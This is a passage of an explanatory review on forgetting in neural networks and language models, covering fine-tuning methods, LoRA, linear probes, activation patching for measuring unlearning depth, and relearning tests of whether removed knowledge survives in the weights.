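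A lower learning rate also reduces forgetting. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned models at different rates until they reached the same loss on Spanish. Lower rates caused less forgetting, but each further reduction helped less, and halving the rate roughly doubled the number of steps needed. With replay, the models could train at a high rate and still forget little. A higher rate does not always lead to more learning. When Cho and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model at their lowest rate, it gained 12 points on the new task and kept 97% of its earlier correct answers on other tests. At a rate 100 times higher, it kept 33% and got worse at the new task.

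In theory, a lack of rehearsal can produce pure suppression. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of an old component and a new one, each used a certain proportion of the time. Training on new data alone reduces the old component's proportion to zero but leaves the component itself correct, so restoring the proportion would restore everything. The theorem assumes that the old component stays fixed, which is not guaranteed in a real network whose components share weights.

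### Learning from the model's own outputs

Most fine-tuning is supervised, meaning that the model learns to reproduce answers written by people or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on the same prompts. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings for each method to compare forgetting at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on earlier tasks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most steeply in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the earlier ones.

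Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. They took a small network that had learned to recognise clothes and to tell odd digits from even ones, and trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so the task had many correct solutions. The KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned network, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved, including one weighted by Fisher information as in elastic weight consolidation, explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

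If this is right, the answers a network is trained on should affect forgetting more than the training algorithm does. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels for the digits were closest to the original network's outputs. A network trained on those labels with supervised learning forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning.

A small example shows why training a model on its own outputs keeps it close to where it started. Suppose the model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and a wrong answer 0.4. If it samples answers and trains on the correct ones, the probabilities of the two correct answers become 0.83 and 0.17. If it trains on a teacher that always writes the second answer, they become 0 and 1. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.51 in the first case and 2.30 in the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that 0.51 is the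 smallest divergence possible for a model that is always right. Their proof measures KL divergence in the opposite direction from the forgetting law, but the gap is small, since the proof's direction still explained 93% of the forgetting in the digit network.

Reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely, which could instead explain why it forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with a version that learns only from the model's own correct answers, and it behaved like full reinforcement learning. A method that used wrong answers from another model behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

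Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights, and also attributed it to training on the model's own outputs. Those outputs have to be fairly recent. Supervised training on correct answers that the model wrote before fine-tuning still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but regenerating the answers at the start of each pass removed much of the forgetting. The paper also describes a simulated case in which supervised training causes less forgetting, because the starting model is a single bell curve that has to move to reach the new task. Chen and colleagues think a language model is more like several curves, one of which can move while the others stay in place.

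However, training a model on its own outputs does not always prevent forgetting. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, fine-tuned models on news-style and medical documents, where no checker can score an answer. Training on the model's own rewordings of the documents caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning, and so did adding a KL penalty. Marek and colleagues' penalty worked well, but they applied it to text resembling the old data. A penalty applied to the new documents would do less to protect the old answers.

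Reinforcement learning also causes forgetting. As a model improves, the questions it can learn from change, so even a fixed dataset behaves like a sequence of tasks. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, saved the successful answers from a reinforcement learning run and used them for supervised training, either in their original order or shuffled. For a 3-billion-weight Llama model learning to program, success rates fell from each problem's best by an average of 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 points with the shuffled one. Once a model never produces a correct answer, it earns no reward for that answer, so reinforcement learning cannot bring it back, even if the weights still hold what it would need.

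KL divergence compares outputs, so it can't separate suppression from erasure. Shenfeld and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't explain why a shift on the new task disrupts old abilities. A finding by Padmanabhan and colleagues may help explain it. The skills that late training had improved most, such as following instructions, fell most after fine-tuning, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the earlier gain and the later drop. Fine-tuning seems to have pushed the models back towards their behaviour before late training. This could be suppression, if late training had mainly made existing abilities easier to use, or erasure of whatever late training had added.

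### The dispute over low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the model uses

$$W'=W+\gamma AB$$

where $A$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $B$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\gamma$ is a fixed scale. The rank $r$ is small. With $r=16$ and a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, LoRA trains less than 1% as many numbers as full fine-tuning. This limits the directions in which the weights can move, which might protect old answers.

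*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B. After training on 20 billion tokens of computer code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5% on three tests of common sense and school science, while the best LoRA model averaged 61.7%. LoRA also learned less, solving 22.4% of programming problems compared with 26.3% for full fine-tuning. After training on mathematics, the two methods had nearly equal averages on the same three tests, with 61.6% for LoRA at the highest rank and 61.3% for full fine-tuning.

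Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot more in the model they fine-tuned on mathematics. They measured forgetting by the loss on general text instead of by test scores. The disagreement most likely comes from the learning rate. Biderman and colleagues searched for the best rate for each method and found LoRA very sensitive to it, whereas Marek and colleagues used one low rate for all methods and trained until the loss on held-out mathematics stopped improving. A rate that works well for full fine-tuning may work badly for LoRA. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA usually forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, but forgot more at high learning rates. LoRA probably does reduce forgetting when tuned properly, though not reliably.

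As long as the developer keeps the LoRA addition $\gamma AB$ separate from the frozen weights, removing it restores the original model exactly, so any forgetting is suppression. If the developer adds it into the weights and publishes only the sum, nobody else can simply subtract it, and whether they can recover the old ability is an open question.

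## What remains in the network's internal representations

A network's answers all pass through its output layer, so a fault there can hide what the earlier layers still compute. Researchers therefore study the network's representations, the patterns of internal activations that its inputs produce, usually with a linear probe.

### Training a probe

To train a probe, researchers freeze the network's weights, run labelled examples of the old task through it and record the activations that feed the output layer. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations for input $x$, the probe picks the class $k$ with the highest score

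$$w_k\cdot\phi(x)+b_k$$

This training changes only the probe's own parameters, $w_k$ and $b_k$. A probe does the same calculation as an output layer, so it is in effect a new output layer fitted to the network in its current state. The researchers train one probe right after the network learns the old task and another after it learns the new one, then compare their accuracy on examples that neither probe was trained on.

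Lanzillotta and colleagues use this comparison to define two kinds of forgetting. Shallow forgetting is the fall in the network's own accuracy, and deep forgetting is the fall in the probe's. In the notation of the accuracy matrix, with $A^*$ for the accuracy of a probe, they are

$$F_{\text{shallow}}=A(j,j)-A(i,j)\qquad\qquad F_{\text{deep}}=A^*(j,j)-A^*(i,j)$$

for task $j$ after a later stage $i$. Both animal networks that fell to 10% have severe shallow forgetting. Only the one that no longer separates foxes from badgers has severe deep forgetting.

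Suppose training on a new task only shuffled the order of the activations that feed the old output layer. The network's answers on the old task would become nonsense, but a new probe would do as well as the old one. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) give this extreme example in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, and their experiments suggest that something a little like it happens in practice. They split CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, into two tasks of five classes each. After a network had learned the second task, its accuracy on the first had fallen from about 85% to 64%, while probe accuracy had fallen only from 85.8% to 80.1%. Nearly all of the loss in probe accuracy was in the last layers, and probes on the two earliest blocks of layers improved slightly.

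Probes can also show that a design choice helped when accuracy doesn't. In a sequence of ten tasks, an ordinary network's accuracy on the first task fell from 82% to 21%, and a network four times as wide also ended at 21%. But a probe got 65% on the ordinary network and 70.5% on the wide one.

### Change is not loss

Earlier work on the same two CIFAR-10 tasks had found what looked like far worse damage in the last layers. It relied on centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similar two representations of the same inputs are:

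$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|\,\|YY^\top\|}$$

Each row of $X$ holds one network's activations for one input, and the same row of $Y$ holds the other network's activations for that input. Every column has mean zero. The entries of $XX^\top$ measure how similar the first network's activations are for each pair of inputs, and $YY^\top$ does the same for the second network. The formula multiplies these two tables entry by entry, sums the products and divides by the product of the tables' norms. CKA is 1 if both networks arrange the inputs in the same way and close to 0 if the arrangements have little in common. In the last block of the CIFAR-10 network, the CKA between the representations before and after the second task was 0.22, although the probe's accuracy had fallen by less than six points.

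CKA ignores rotations and uniform scaling, but not uneven stretching. If a representation had 25 equally strong, uncorrelated features and training made one of them 100 times stronger, CKA would drop to 0.20, yet a probe could compensate by dividing a single weight by 100. A low CKA therefore shows that a representation has changed a lot, but it is weak evidence that any information has been lost.

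### Why a little replay protects the features

Lanzillotta and colleagues used probes to find out what replay protects. They trained convolutional ResNets and vision transformers on ten tasks in turn, using photographs from CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and a collection of 200 bird species. Some networks started from random weights and others from pretrained ones. The share of old photographs available for replay ranged from none to all.

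A small buffer of old photographs was enough to prevent most deep forgetting. Preventing shallow forgetting required a much larger one, and the gap between the two closed only when the networks replayed nearly all the old photographs. Pretrained networks had almost no deep forgetting even with very little replay. The gap also depended on the output layer. In one variant, with 5% replay and a last hidden layer of ten units, networks with a single output layer for all classes had 52 points of shallow forgetting and 26 of deep forgetting. Networks with a separate output layer for each task had 18 and 15.

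A few photographs can preserve the features but not the output layer because they are too few to determine where the boundary between classes should be. Suppose the buffer holds three foxes and three badgers. Training pulls each set of three into a tight clump, and many boundaries separate the two clumps perfectly. The loss does not favour any of these boundaries, so the output layer can easily settle on one that cuts through the middle of the foxes outside the buffer. The clumps also end up farther from the centre than the true class averages. To check that this matters, Lanzillotta and colleagues built simple classifiers from the averages and spreads of the classes. Replacing the true averages with those of the buffer lowered accuracy, and replacing the spreads as well brought it below that of the network itself.

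The probe avoids the problem by training on all the old photographs, which someone with only the buffer can't do. The features it detects may therefore be of limited use to an engineer who has thrown the data away. Still, even a few examples can help. Davari and colleagues used networks trained with a loss that pulls examples of the same class together, and assigned each photograph to the nearest class average, computed from five examples per class. This gave 48% accuracy on the first of ten tasks.

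Without replay, what remains of the old classes slowly shrinks. The cause is weight decay, a common setting that makes every weight slightly smaller at each training step. Once a network has fitted the new task, according to the analysis by Lanzillotta and colleagues, its gradients affect the features only along the directions that separate the current classes. What is left of the old classes lies outside those directions, so nothing counteracts the decay:

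$$\mu(t)=(1-\eta\lambda)^{\,t-t_0}\,\mu(t_0)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average representation of an old class, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay, and $t-t_0$ is the number of steps since the network fitted the new task. With the settings they used for a ResNet on CIFAR-100 ($\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$), each step shrinks the average by one part in 100,000. It would take about 69,000 steps to halve, longer than training on four tasks, so this decay is too slow to explain why accuracy collapses at the start of a new task.

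The old classes blur into one another because their average features shrink to zero while the spread within each class does not. If the spread shrank in proportion, a probe could compensate by using larger weights. The spread grows with the size of the new classes' features. Weight decay limits that size, so it also gives the old classes some protection. The theory predicts that with any replay, the old classes stay separable to some degree. However, the theory describes the limit of very long training and rests on the hypothesis that forgotten classes behave like classes the network never learned. In support of this hypothesis, soon after a switch to a new task, the old classes' averages along the directions in use were as close to zero as those of classes the network had not yet been trained on.

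### When a probe succeeds

If forgotten classes resemble classes that the network never learned, a probe's accuracy is little evidence of what the network retained unless it is compared with the same probe's accuracy on a network that never learned them. The probe trains on the old labels, so it could be learning the old task by itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. They probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. Nothing about language predicts these tags, so a probe can only memorise them. A linear probe got 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%.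 The gap between the two scores, which they call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. The larger probe's high score is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, which is a good reason to keep probes simple.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, call the distinction between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that learns it a false dichotomy, because a probe can only learn a task from information that the representation contains. They recommend always using the most accurate probe available, since it gives the best estimate of that information. They also point out that a representation can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does, and that a language model loses none of this information if it gives every sentence a different representation.

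The amount of information in a network's representation is a poor measure of forgetting. A photograph of a fox contains everything needed to identify the fox, and so does any representation from which the photograph could be reconstructed, even if it comes from a network with random weights. Training makes the information easier to extract, so a study of forgetting needs to test whether extraction is still easier than it would be in a network that never learned the task.

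In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained a network on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, leaving out aeroplanes. The network never answered "aeroplane", so it scored 0% on aeroplane photographs. A linear probe trained on its features with all ten labels still recognised 45% of the aeroplanes, presumably because features learned for other classes, such as birds and ships, are also useful for aeroplanes.

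A fair measure of what a network has kept would subtract this baseline and ask how much of the advantage from training is left:

$$\text{share kept}=\frac{A^*_{\text{after}}-A^*_{\text{never}}}{A^*_{\text{before}}-A^*_{\text{never}}}$$

A probe on the network trained on all ten classes recognised 98% of the aeroplanes. Yong and colleagues also applied several unlearning methods, which try to make a trained network forget chosen material. Four of them reduced the network's own accuracy on aeroplanes to almost zero but left probe accuracy at 70% to 83%, so the share kept was between 47% and 72%. With a fifth method, SCRUB, probe accuracy was 46% and the share kept was only 2%. The SCRUB network still had a CKA score of only 0.52 against the retrained networks, which averaged 0.80 with one another. Given how CKA reacts to stretching, this difference isn't good evidence that the SCRUB network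 kept anything about aeroplanes.

Davari and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result lacks this baseline. If a probe on a network trained only on the second task scored a hypothetical but plausible 70% on the first, the share kept would be 64%, and the fall of less than six points would be less reassuring. In some of their longer task sequences, probe accuracy on the first task even rose as training continued without any photographs from earlier tasks. Later tasks had probably improved the features in general, so a high probe score late in a sequence may reflect little of what the network learned from the first task.

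Other designs reduce the chance that the probe itself supplies the information it finds. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear map from a network's current activations to its activations right after learning the old task. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, to see which old features were still active. Many that seemed to have vanished came back once the map was applied, though fewer did as the network learned more tasks. But the map is trained on the old network's activations, so it too may put back some of what it finds. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter test on an artificial grammar. It trains the probe only on rules that the network still uses, then tests it on rules that fine-tuning removed.

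### When a probe fails

A probe may fail because it is too simple or attached to the wrong layer. It may also fail because the knowledge is still in the weights but the network no longer turns it into activations. Suppose a unit responds to foxes and outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If later training adds a large negative constant to that sum, the unit outputs zero for every photograph, and no probe on its output, however powerful, can recover any information. The weights that picked out foxes are still there, though, and removing that one constant would restore the unit's response.

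Fine-tuning may also suppress knowledge in language models without erasing it. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, describe a 2024 study by Hong and colleagues of models fine-tuned to unlearn facts. The layers they studied store vectors and add them to the model's activations in varying amounts. Fine-tuning changed those amounts in the last layers but did not change the stored vectors. A near-maximum deep-forgetting score could therefore reflect suppression, even though Lanzillotta and colleagues describe deep forgetting as irreversible.

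### Activation patching

A successful probe shows that a classifier can find information in the activations, but not that the network could use it. Activation patching tests whether it could. Researchers run a model on an input, replace the activations at one layer with activations from another run, and see how the output changes after the remaining layers process them. The replacements can come from the same model on a different input, or from a different model on the same input. No one has to train a classifier, since the test uses the model's own later layers instead.

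Lee and colleagues turned this into a measure of how thoroughly a language model has unlearned something, the Unlearning Depth Score. It needs three models:

- the full model, trained on everything, including the forget set (the material to remove)
- the retrained reference model, trained without the forget set
- the unlearned model, made from the full model by an unlearning method

Lee and colleagues patch activations only into the full model, because it was trained on the forget set and can use any trace of it in the activations it receives. The test questions come from TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. For each question, they feed in the correct answer and record the log-probability that the full model gives to each token of the key phrase, such as a name or a genre.

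Stage 1 replaces the full model's activations with the reference model's, one layer at a time and only at the positions where the model predicts the key phrase, and measures how far the average log-probability drops. A large drop means the full model's activations at that layer carry knowledge the reference model lacks. The method ignores layers where the drop is 0.05 or less.

Stage 2 repeats the procedure with activations from the unlearned model. If unlearning removed the knowledge, these should hurt as much as the reference model's did. If it is still there, they should hardly hurt at all. The erasure ratio for layer $l$ is the second drop divided by the first, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

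$$r_l=\frac{\Delta_l^{(2)}}{\Delta_l^{(1)}}\qquad\qquad \text{score}=\frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{(1)}\,r_l}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{(1)}}$$

The score for a question is the average of these ratios, weighted by the stage 1 drops so that layers carrying more of the knowledge count more. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means the unlearned model's activations are no more help than the reference model's.

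In one example, the correct answer was "historical fiction", and the unlearned model had been trained to prefer "I don't know". At layer 13, patching from the reference model lowered the log-probability by 1.299, which cuts a typical token's probability to 27% of its original value. Patching from the unlearned model lowered it by only 0.299, which leaves 74%. The erasure ratio is 0.299/1.299, or 0.23. At layer 15 the drops were 1.713 and 0.436, for a ratio of 0.25. Together, these two layers would score (0.299 + 0.436)/(1.299 + 1.713), or 0.24. The score over all the layers that counted was 0.21, which means that most of the knowledge was still in the activations.

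The logit lens, which passes a layer's activations straight to the model's output layer, gave a very different result for the same question. It put erasure at 0.80, and the knowledge appeared to be gone from several middle layers. Lee and colleagues attribute this to distortion of the activations by unlearning. The output layer can't decode the distorted activations directly, but the layers in between can still correct them.

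### How far to trust the score

To test the Unlearning Depth Score, Lee and colleagues used 60 versions of a Llama model with a billion weights, half of them trained on data that included the forget set and half on data that did not. They calculated how often each measure correctly ranked a randomly chosen pair of models, one from each half. Guessing would give 0.5, while the Unlearning Depth Score reached 0.971 and CKA reached 0.648. A model's Unlearning Depth Score also rises in step with the share of the forget set it has not seen, and a model that had not seen half of the set scored 0.50.

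The best output-only measure, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, scored 0.947, so patching had only a small advantage at this task. Its advantage was larger in a second test, on 150 models that Lee and colleagues had unlearned by eight methods. They checked whether each measure stayed stable when they compressed a model's weights to 4 bits or briefly retrained the model on the forget set. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, the Unlearning Depth Score got 0.932, the best output measure from the first test got 0.379, and CKA got 0.026.

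Neither test fully shows whether the score can be used to distinguish erasure from suppression. The 60 models had either learned the material normally or never been trained on it, so none had learned it and then had it suppressed. For the 150 unlearned models, nobody has independently established whether the material was erased or suppressed. All the models in both tests were small and came from a single benchmark.

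The main practical limit is that the method needs a retrained reference model. Training a second copy of a large language model without certain documents can cost as much as training the first, and developers rarely have such a copy. Lee and colleagues tried leaving out stage 1 and averaging the stage 2 drops over all layers. This ranked the 150 models almost exactly as the full score did, with a correlation of 0.994, so a developer could still use it to choose between unlearning methods. But without stage 1, a drop of 0.4 could mean that the knowledge is gone or that most of it is left, depending on how far the reference model's activations would have lowered the same answer.

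Patching, like probing, works on activations, so it can miss a fact that is still stored in the weights. If unlearning had deactivated the units that retrieve the fact, the unlearned model's activations could match the reference model's at every layer, and the score would be 1 even though the fact remained.

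## Relearning tests and what fast recovery shows

Retraining works on the weights directly, unlike probing and patching. If a network learns its old task much faster the second time, some of the old learning may have survived, even if its answers and activations showed no sign of it. Psychologists used this method on people long before anyone tried it on networks.

### Savings

Some memories are too weak to recall but still make a difference when someone learns the same thing again. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), measured them by the work they saved. In 1879 and 1880 he memorised rows of 13 nonsense syllables, usually eight rows at a time, until he could recite each row twice without a mistake. He relearned them after intervals that ranged from 19 minutes to 31 days. Savings is the share of the original work that he no longer had to do:

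$$\text{savings}=\frac{N_{\text{first}}-N_{\text{again}}}{N_{\text{first}}}$$

Here $N$ is the amount of work, which can be measured in repetitions, seconds or training steps. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) gives the example of a list that takes 25 repetitions to learn and 20 to relearn, for savings of 20%. If relearning takes as much work as learning did, savings are zero.

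Ebbinghaus worked in seconds, and his own formula leaves out the time he spent reciting, since he had to recite the rows however well he knew them:

$$Q=\frac{100\,D}{L-85}$$

$L$ is the time he took to learn eight rows the first time, $D$ is the time he saved when relearning them, and 85 is his estimate of the seconds he spent reciting. If he had needed 1,085 seconds the first time and 585 the second, he would have saved 50%. His measured savings were 58% after 19 minutes, 33.7% after a day and about a fifth after a month. Murre and Dros got similar results when Dros spent 70 hours repeating the experiment on himself. Psychologists later came to consider savings less reliable than other measures of memory, and later versions of the method have people learn to a lower standard, such as half the items correct.

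Ebbinghaus wanted to compare the work of relearning with the work of learning when no trace of earlier learning exists. He used his own first learning to estimate the latter. This is reasonable for a well-practised adult, whose general ability to memorise syllables hardly changes in a month, but much less so for a network, which may have started its first learning from random weights and has learned many useful things since.

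Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the addition experiment with a better comparison. They trained their network for 40 passes on the ones sums and then 40 on the twos, before retraining it on the ones mixed with the threes, which were new to it. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and to 97.5% in five, but the network did about as well on the threes over the same five passes. It did better on the ones only over the first 25 passes as a whole. A network trained on both sets from the start learned them equally easily, so the difference must have come from the earlier training on the ones. The first network had retained something, but probably much less than the jump to 97.5% suggests. Much of the speed may have come from having learned other sums with similar inputs.

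### Old associations that return without practice

Retraining a network on some of its old material can also improve its performance on old material that it does not practise. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, trained a network on 100 pairs of random patterns, each pattern a string of ten zeros and ones, until it had learned them perfectly. They then trained it on five new pairs, which increased its error on the old ones. When they retrained it on 50 of the old pairs, its error on the other 50 at first fell almost as quickly as its error on the retrained pairs. Retraining on only 10 pairs also improved its performance on the other 90.

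The pairs were random, so practising some of them gave the network no information about what the others were. But it stored all of them in the same weights. The new training had pushed those weights away from values that suited every old pair, and pushing them back for some pairs also brought them closer to what the rest needed. (Hinton and Plaut gave each connection a second, temporary weight for the retraining, but their explanation works just as well without it.)

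They calculated the size of the effect for a simpler network with no hidden units, after random noise had disturbed its weights. If half the digits in each input are ones, a small amount of retraining on one pair improves another pair, on average, a quarter as much as it improves the first. With 50 pairs in the retraining set, a pair outside the set gets 50 × 0.25, or 12.5 units of improvement, while a pair inside it gets 1 + 49 × 0.25, or 13.25. Pairs outside the set therefore initially improve 94% as fast as those inside it. With 10 pairs in the set, the figure is 77%. The benefit shrinks as retraining continues.

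A network can improve on unpractised items even if it has no memory of them. If the items follow a rule, practising some of them can teach the network that rule and improve its answers to the others, even if it never knew any of them. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) distinguishes this kind of generalisation from recovery, which depends on the original learning.

Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved that recovery occurs in linear networks when the items follow no common rule. If random noise disturbs a network's $n$ weights and the network then completely relearns $n_2$ of its old associations, the error on the others falls by a fraction $n_2/n$ on average. Relearning 50 associations therefore removes half the error in a network with 100 weights but only 5% in one with 1,000, where retraining corrects the weights in just 50 of 1,000 directions.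 They also proved that a control network, which learns new associations instead of relearning old ones, recovers less on average. People seem to show the effect too. In an earlier experiment that Stone and Jupp describe, volunteers learned the positions of letters on an unusual keyboard and partly forgot them. Relearning some positions improved their memory of the rest.

Even unrelated training can briefly improve a network's performance on what it learned earlier. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, trained a network like Hinton and Plaut's on 100 pairs, then on five new ones, and then on another five. In 241 of 380 runs (63%), the first pass through the last five pairs improved performance on the original 100. By the fifth pass, fewer than half the runs still performed better on the original 100 than they had just before training on the last five.

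Their explanation is geometrical. Let $r$ be the distance between the current weights and the old solution, and $d$ the distance between the old solution and the one for the latest pairs. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to a right angle. If training moves the weights a fraction $t$ of the way to the latest solution, their distance from the old one is then given by

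$$\text{distance}^2\approx(1-t)^2r^2+t^2d^2$$

For small $t$ the first term falls faster than the second rises, so the weights move closer to the old solution before they move away. If $d$ is ten times $r$, they are closest about a hundredth of the way along, where they are only 0.5% closer than at the start. Hinton suggested to Harvey and Stone that a more mundane effect might also contribute, since new training can make a network's outputs less extreme, which can reduce its error without any contribution from memory.

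Small, brief improvements of this kind are weak evidence about how much a network has kept. Large ones are stronger evidence. For example, Palit and colleagues saw recall of invented biographies return during training on new people only.

### The argument from fast recovery

Most relearning studies do retrain on the old material, and then the retraining itself might be what teaches it. The usual argument that it isn't goes like this:

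1. The capability returned after very little training.
2. So little training could not have taught it to a network that lacked it.
3. Therefore the network had stored it all along.

The first premise is a measurement, although what counts as "very little" depends on the learning rate and the number of examples per step. The second premise is the problem, because the amount of training needed to teach something depends on what the network already knows.

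Suppose a model took 1,000 steps to learn a task, lost it during later training, and relearned it in 100. By Ebbinghaus's formula, savings are 90%. Now take a comparable model with the same design and the same other training, but which never learned this task. It needs only 150 steps to learn it for the first time, because it already has most of what the task requires. This second model is the right comparison:

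$$\text{savings due to memory}=\frac{N_{\text{never}}-N_{\text{again}}}{N_{\text{never}}}=\frac{150-100}{150}\approx 33\%$$

If the gap holds up when the researchers repeat both runs, the model still has a head start from its old learning, but it is far smaller than 90%. If the comparable model had also needed 100 steps, the relearning speed would be no evidence that the first model had retained anything. This problem is especially serious for language models. A pretrained model can already process the language, recall many facts and answer questions, so it may learn a task from a few hundred examples whether or not it was trained on that task before.

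*Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) includes this comparison in a test for image classifiers that have undergone unlearning of one class. The test uses no photographs for retraining. Instead, it generates random activations for the last layer and labels the ones that the layer classifies with least confidence as the missing class. It then retrains only that layer on these and on activations that the layer confidently assigned to other classes, so the retraining can't teach the network what the class looks like. After several unlearning methods, this made the classifier recognise the class again. But a new last layer can sometimes recognise a class that the network never saw, as the probe for aeroplanes did. Only some of the methods left the class easier to recover than it was in a retrained reference model, and those are the cases that point to surviving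 memory.

Slow relearning is just as open to misreading. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, retrain an unlearned model on the removed data and add up its excess error over the course of the retraining:

$$\text{delay}=\sum_{t=0}^{K}\bigl(\text{error}_t-\text{error}_{\text{fully relearned}}\bigr)$$

This measure uses the whole relearning curve, which is an improvement on counting the steps to a single threshold. But Tran and Woo treat a long delay as a sign of good removal, and designed an unlearning method to make it longer. Their own analysis suggests this is risky. For gradient descent on a convex loss, they show that the delay is at most the starting excess loss times the condition number, which is the ratio between the loss's steepest and shallowest curvature. A high condition number makes any training slow. An unlearning method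 could therefore lengthen the delay by moving the weights to a region where gradient descent is slow, without removing the old knowledge from them.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Training a comparable model that never learned the task takes a lot of compute, and for facts from pretraining it would mean pretraining again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) don't need such a model because they test the retrained model only on facts that the retraining left out.

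In one kind of relearning test, researchers choose facts that an unlearning method was supposed to remove, making sure that none of them helps anyone guess another. For example, knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help anyone work out that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975. The researchers retrain the unlearned model on most of the facts and test it on the rest. If the Juan Carlos fact was held out and the model now gets it right, the retraining can't have taught it the date. More likely, the unlearning had stopped the model from stating a whole group of facts correctly, and retraining on part of the group reversed this for all of them. The design resembles Hinton and Plaut's experiment but uses real facts instead of random patterns.

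Each collection had five parts of 157 questions. Deeb and Roger retrained on four parts (628 questions) and tested on the fifth, then repeated this with a different part held out and averaged the results. They mainly used the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 and three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the loss on the facts to be removed while keeping it low on other text. RMU disturbs the activations that the unwanted material produces. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. All three methods used plain sentences, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed just by damaging the model's handling of one format.

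Three collections contained facts from pretraining. One was about the years of twentieth-century events, one came from a broad exam called MMLU, and one covered hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. With MMLU, Deeb and Roger even held out a different group of subjects from those they retrained on. They measured the result against the original model after the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

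For facts from pretraining, the rate was above 88% with every method when unlearning lowered accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on other material to 25%, the removed years largely came back.

The recovery rate overstates weak recoveries because it does not subtract correct guesses. Suppose the original model scores 60% on four-option questions and the unlearned model reaches 53% after retraining. The recovery rate is 53/60, or 88%, but a model that knew nothing would still have a rate of 42% because guessing earns a score of 25%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores gives a corrected rate of 28/35, or 80%. This correction lowers the figures somewhat, but guessing does not account for all of the recovery.

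The results were very different for a fourth collection, made up of invented names with random birth years, which Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% both after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. If the original model knew nearly all the birth years, guessing would give a rate of about 25%, so very little of the lost knowledge was recovered. Only RMU left most of the birth years recoverable.

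The birthdays also allowed a control that is impossible with facts from pretraining, since nobody has a copy of Llama 3 trained without text about Juan Carlos. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, retrained it on the usual four parts and tested it on the fifth. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, against 25% for guessing, and part of this small excess may come from picking the best of many settings. These figures are plain accuracy, so they aren't comparable with the recovery rates. Retraining on some birthdays therefore teaches a model almost nothing about the others. The other collections lack this control and rely on careful choice of questions. Retraining on them might teach a model some trick for spotting the right option, though the original model, whose accuracy is the denominator of the recovery rate, would have learned the same trick.

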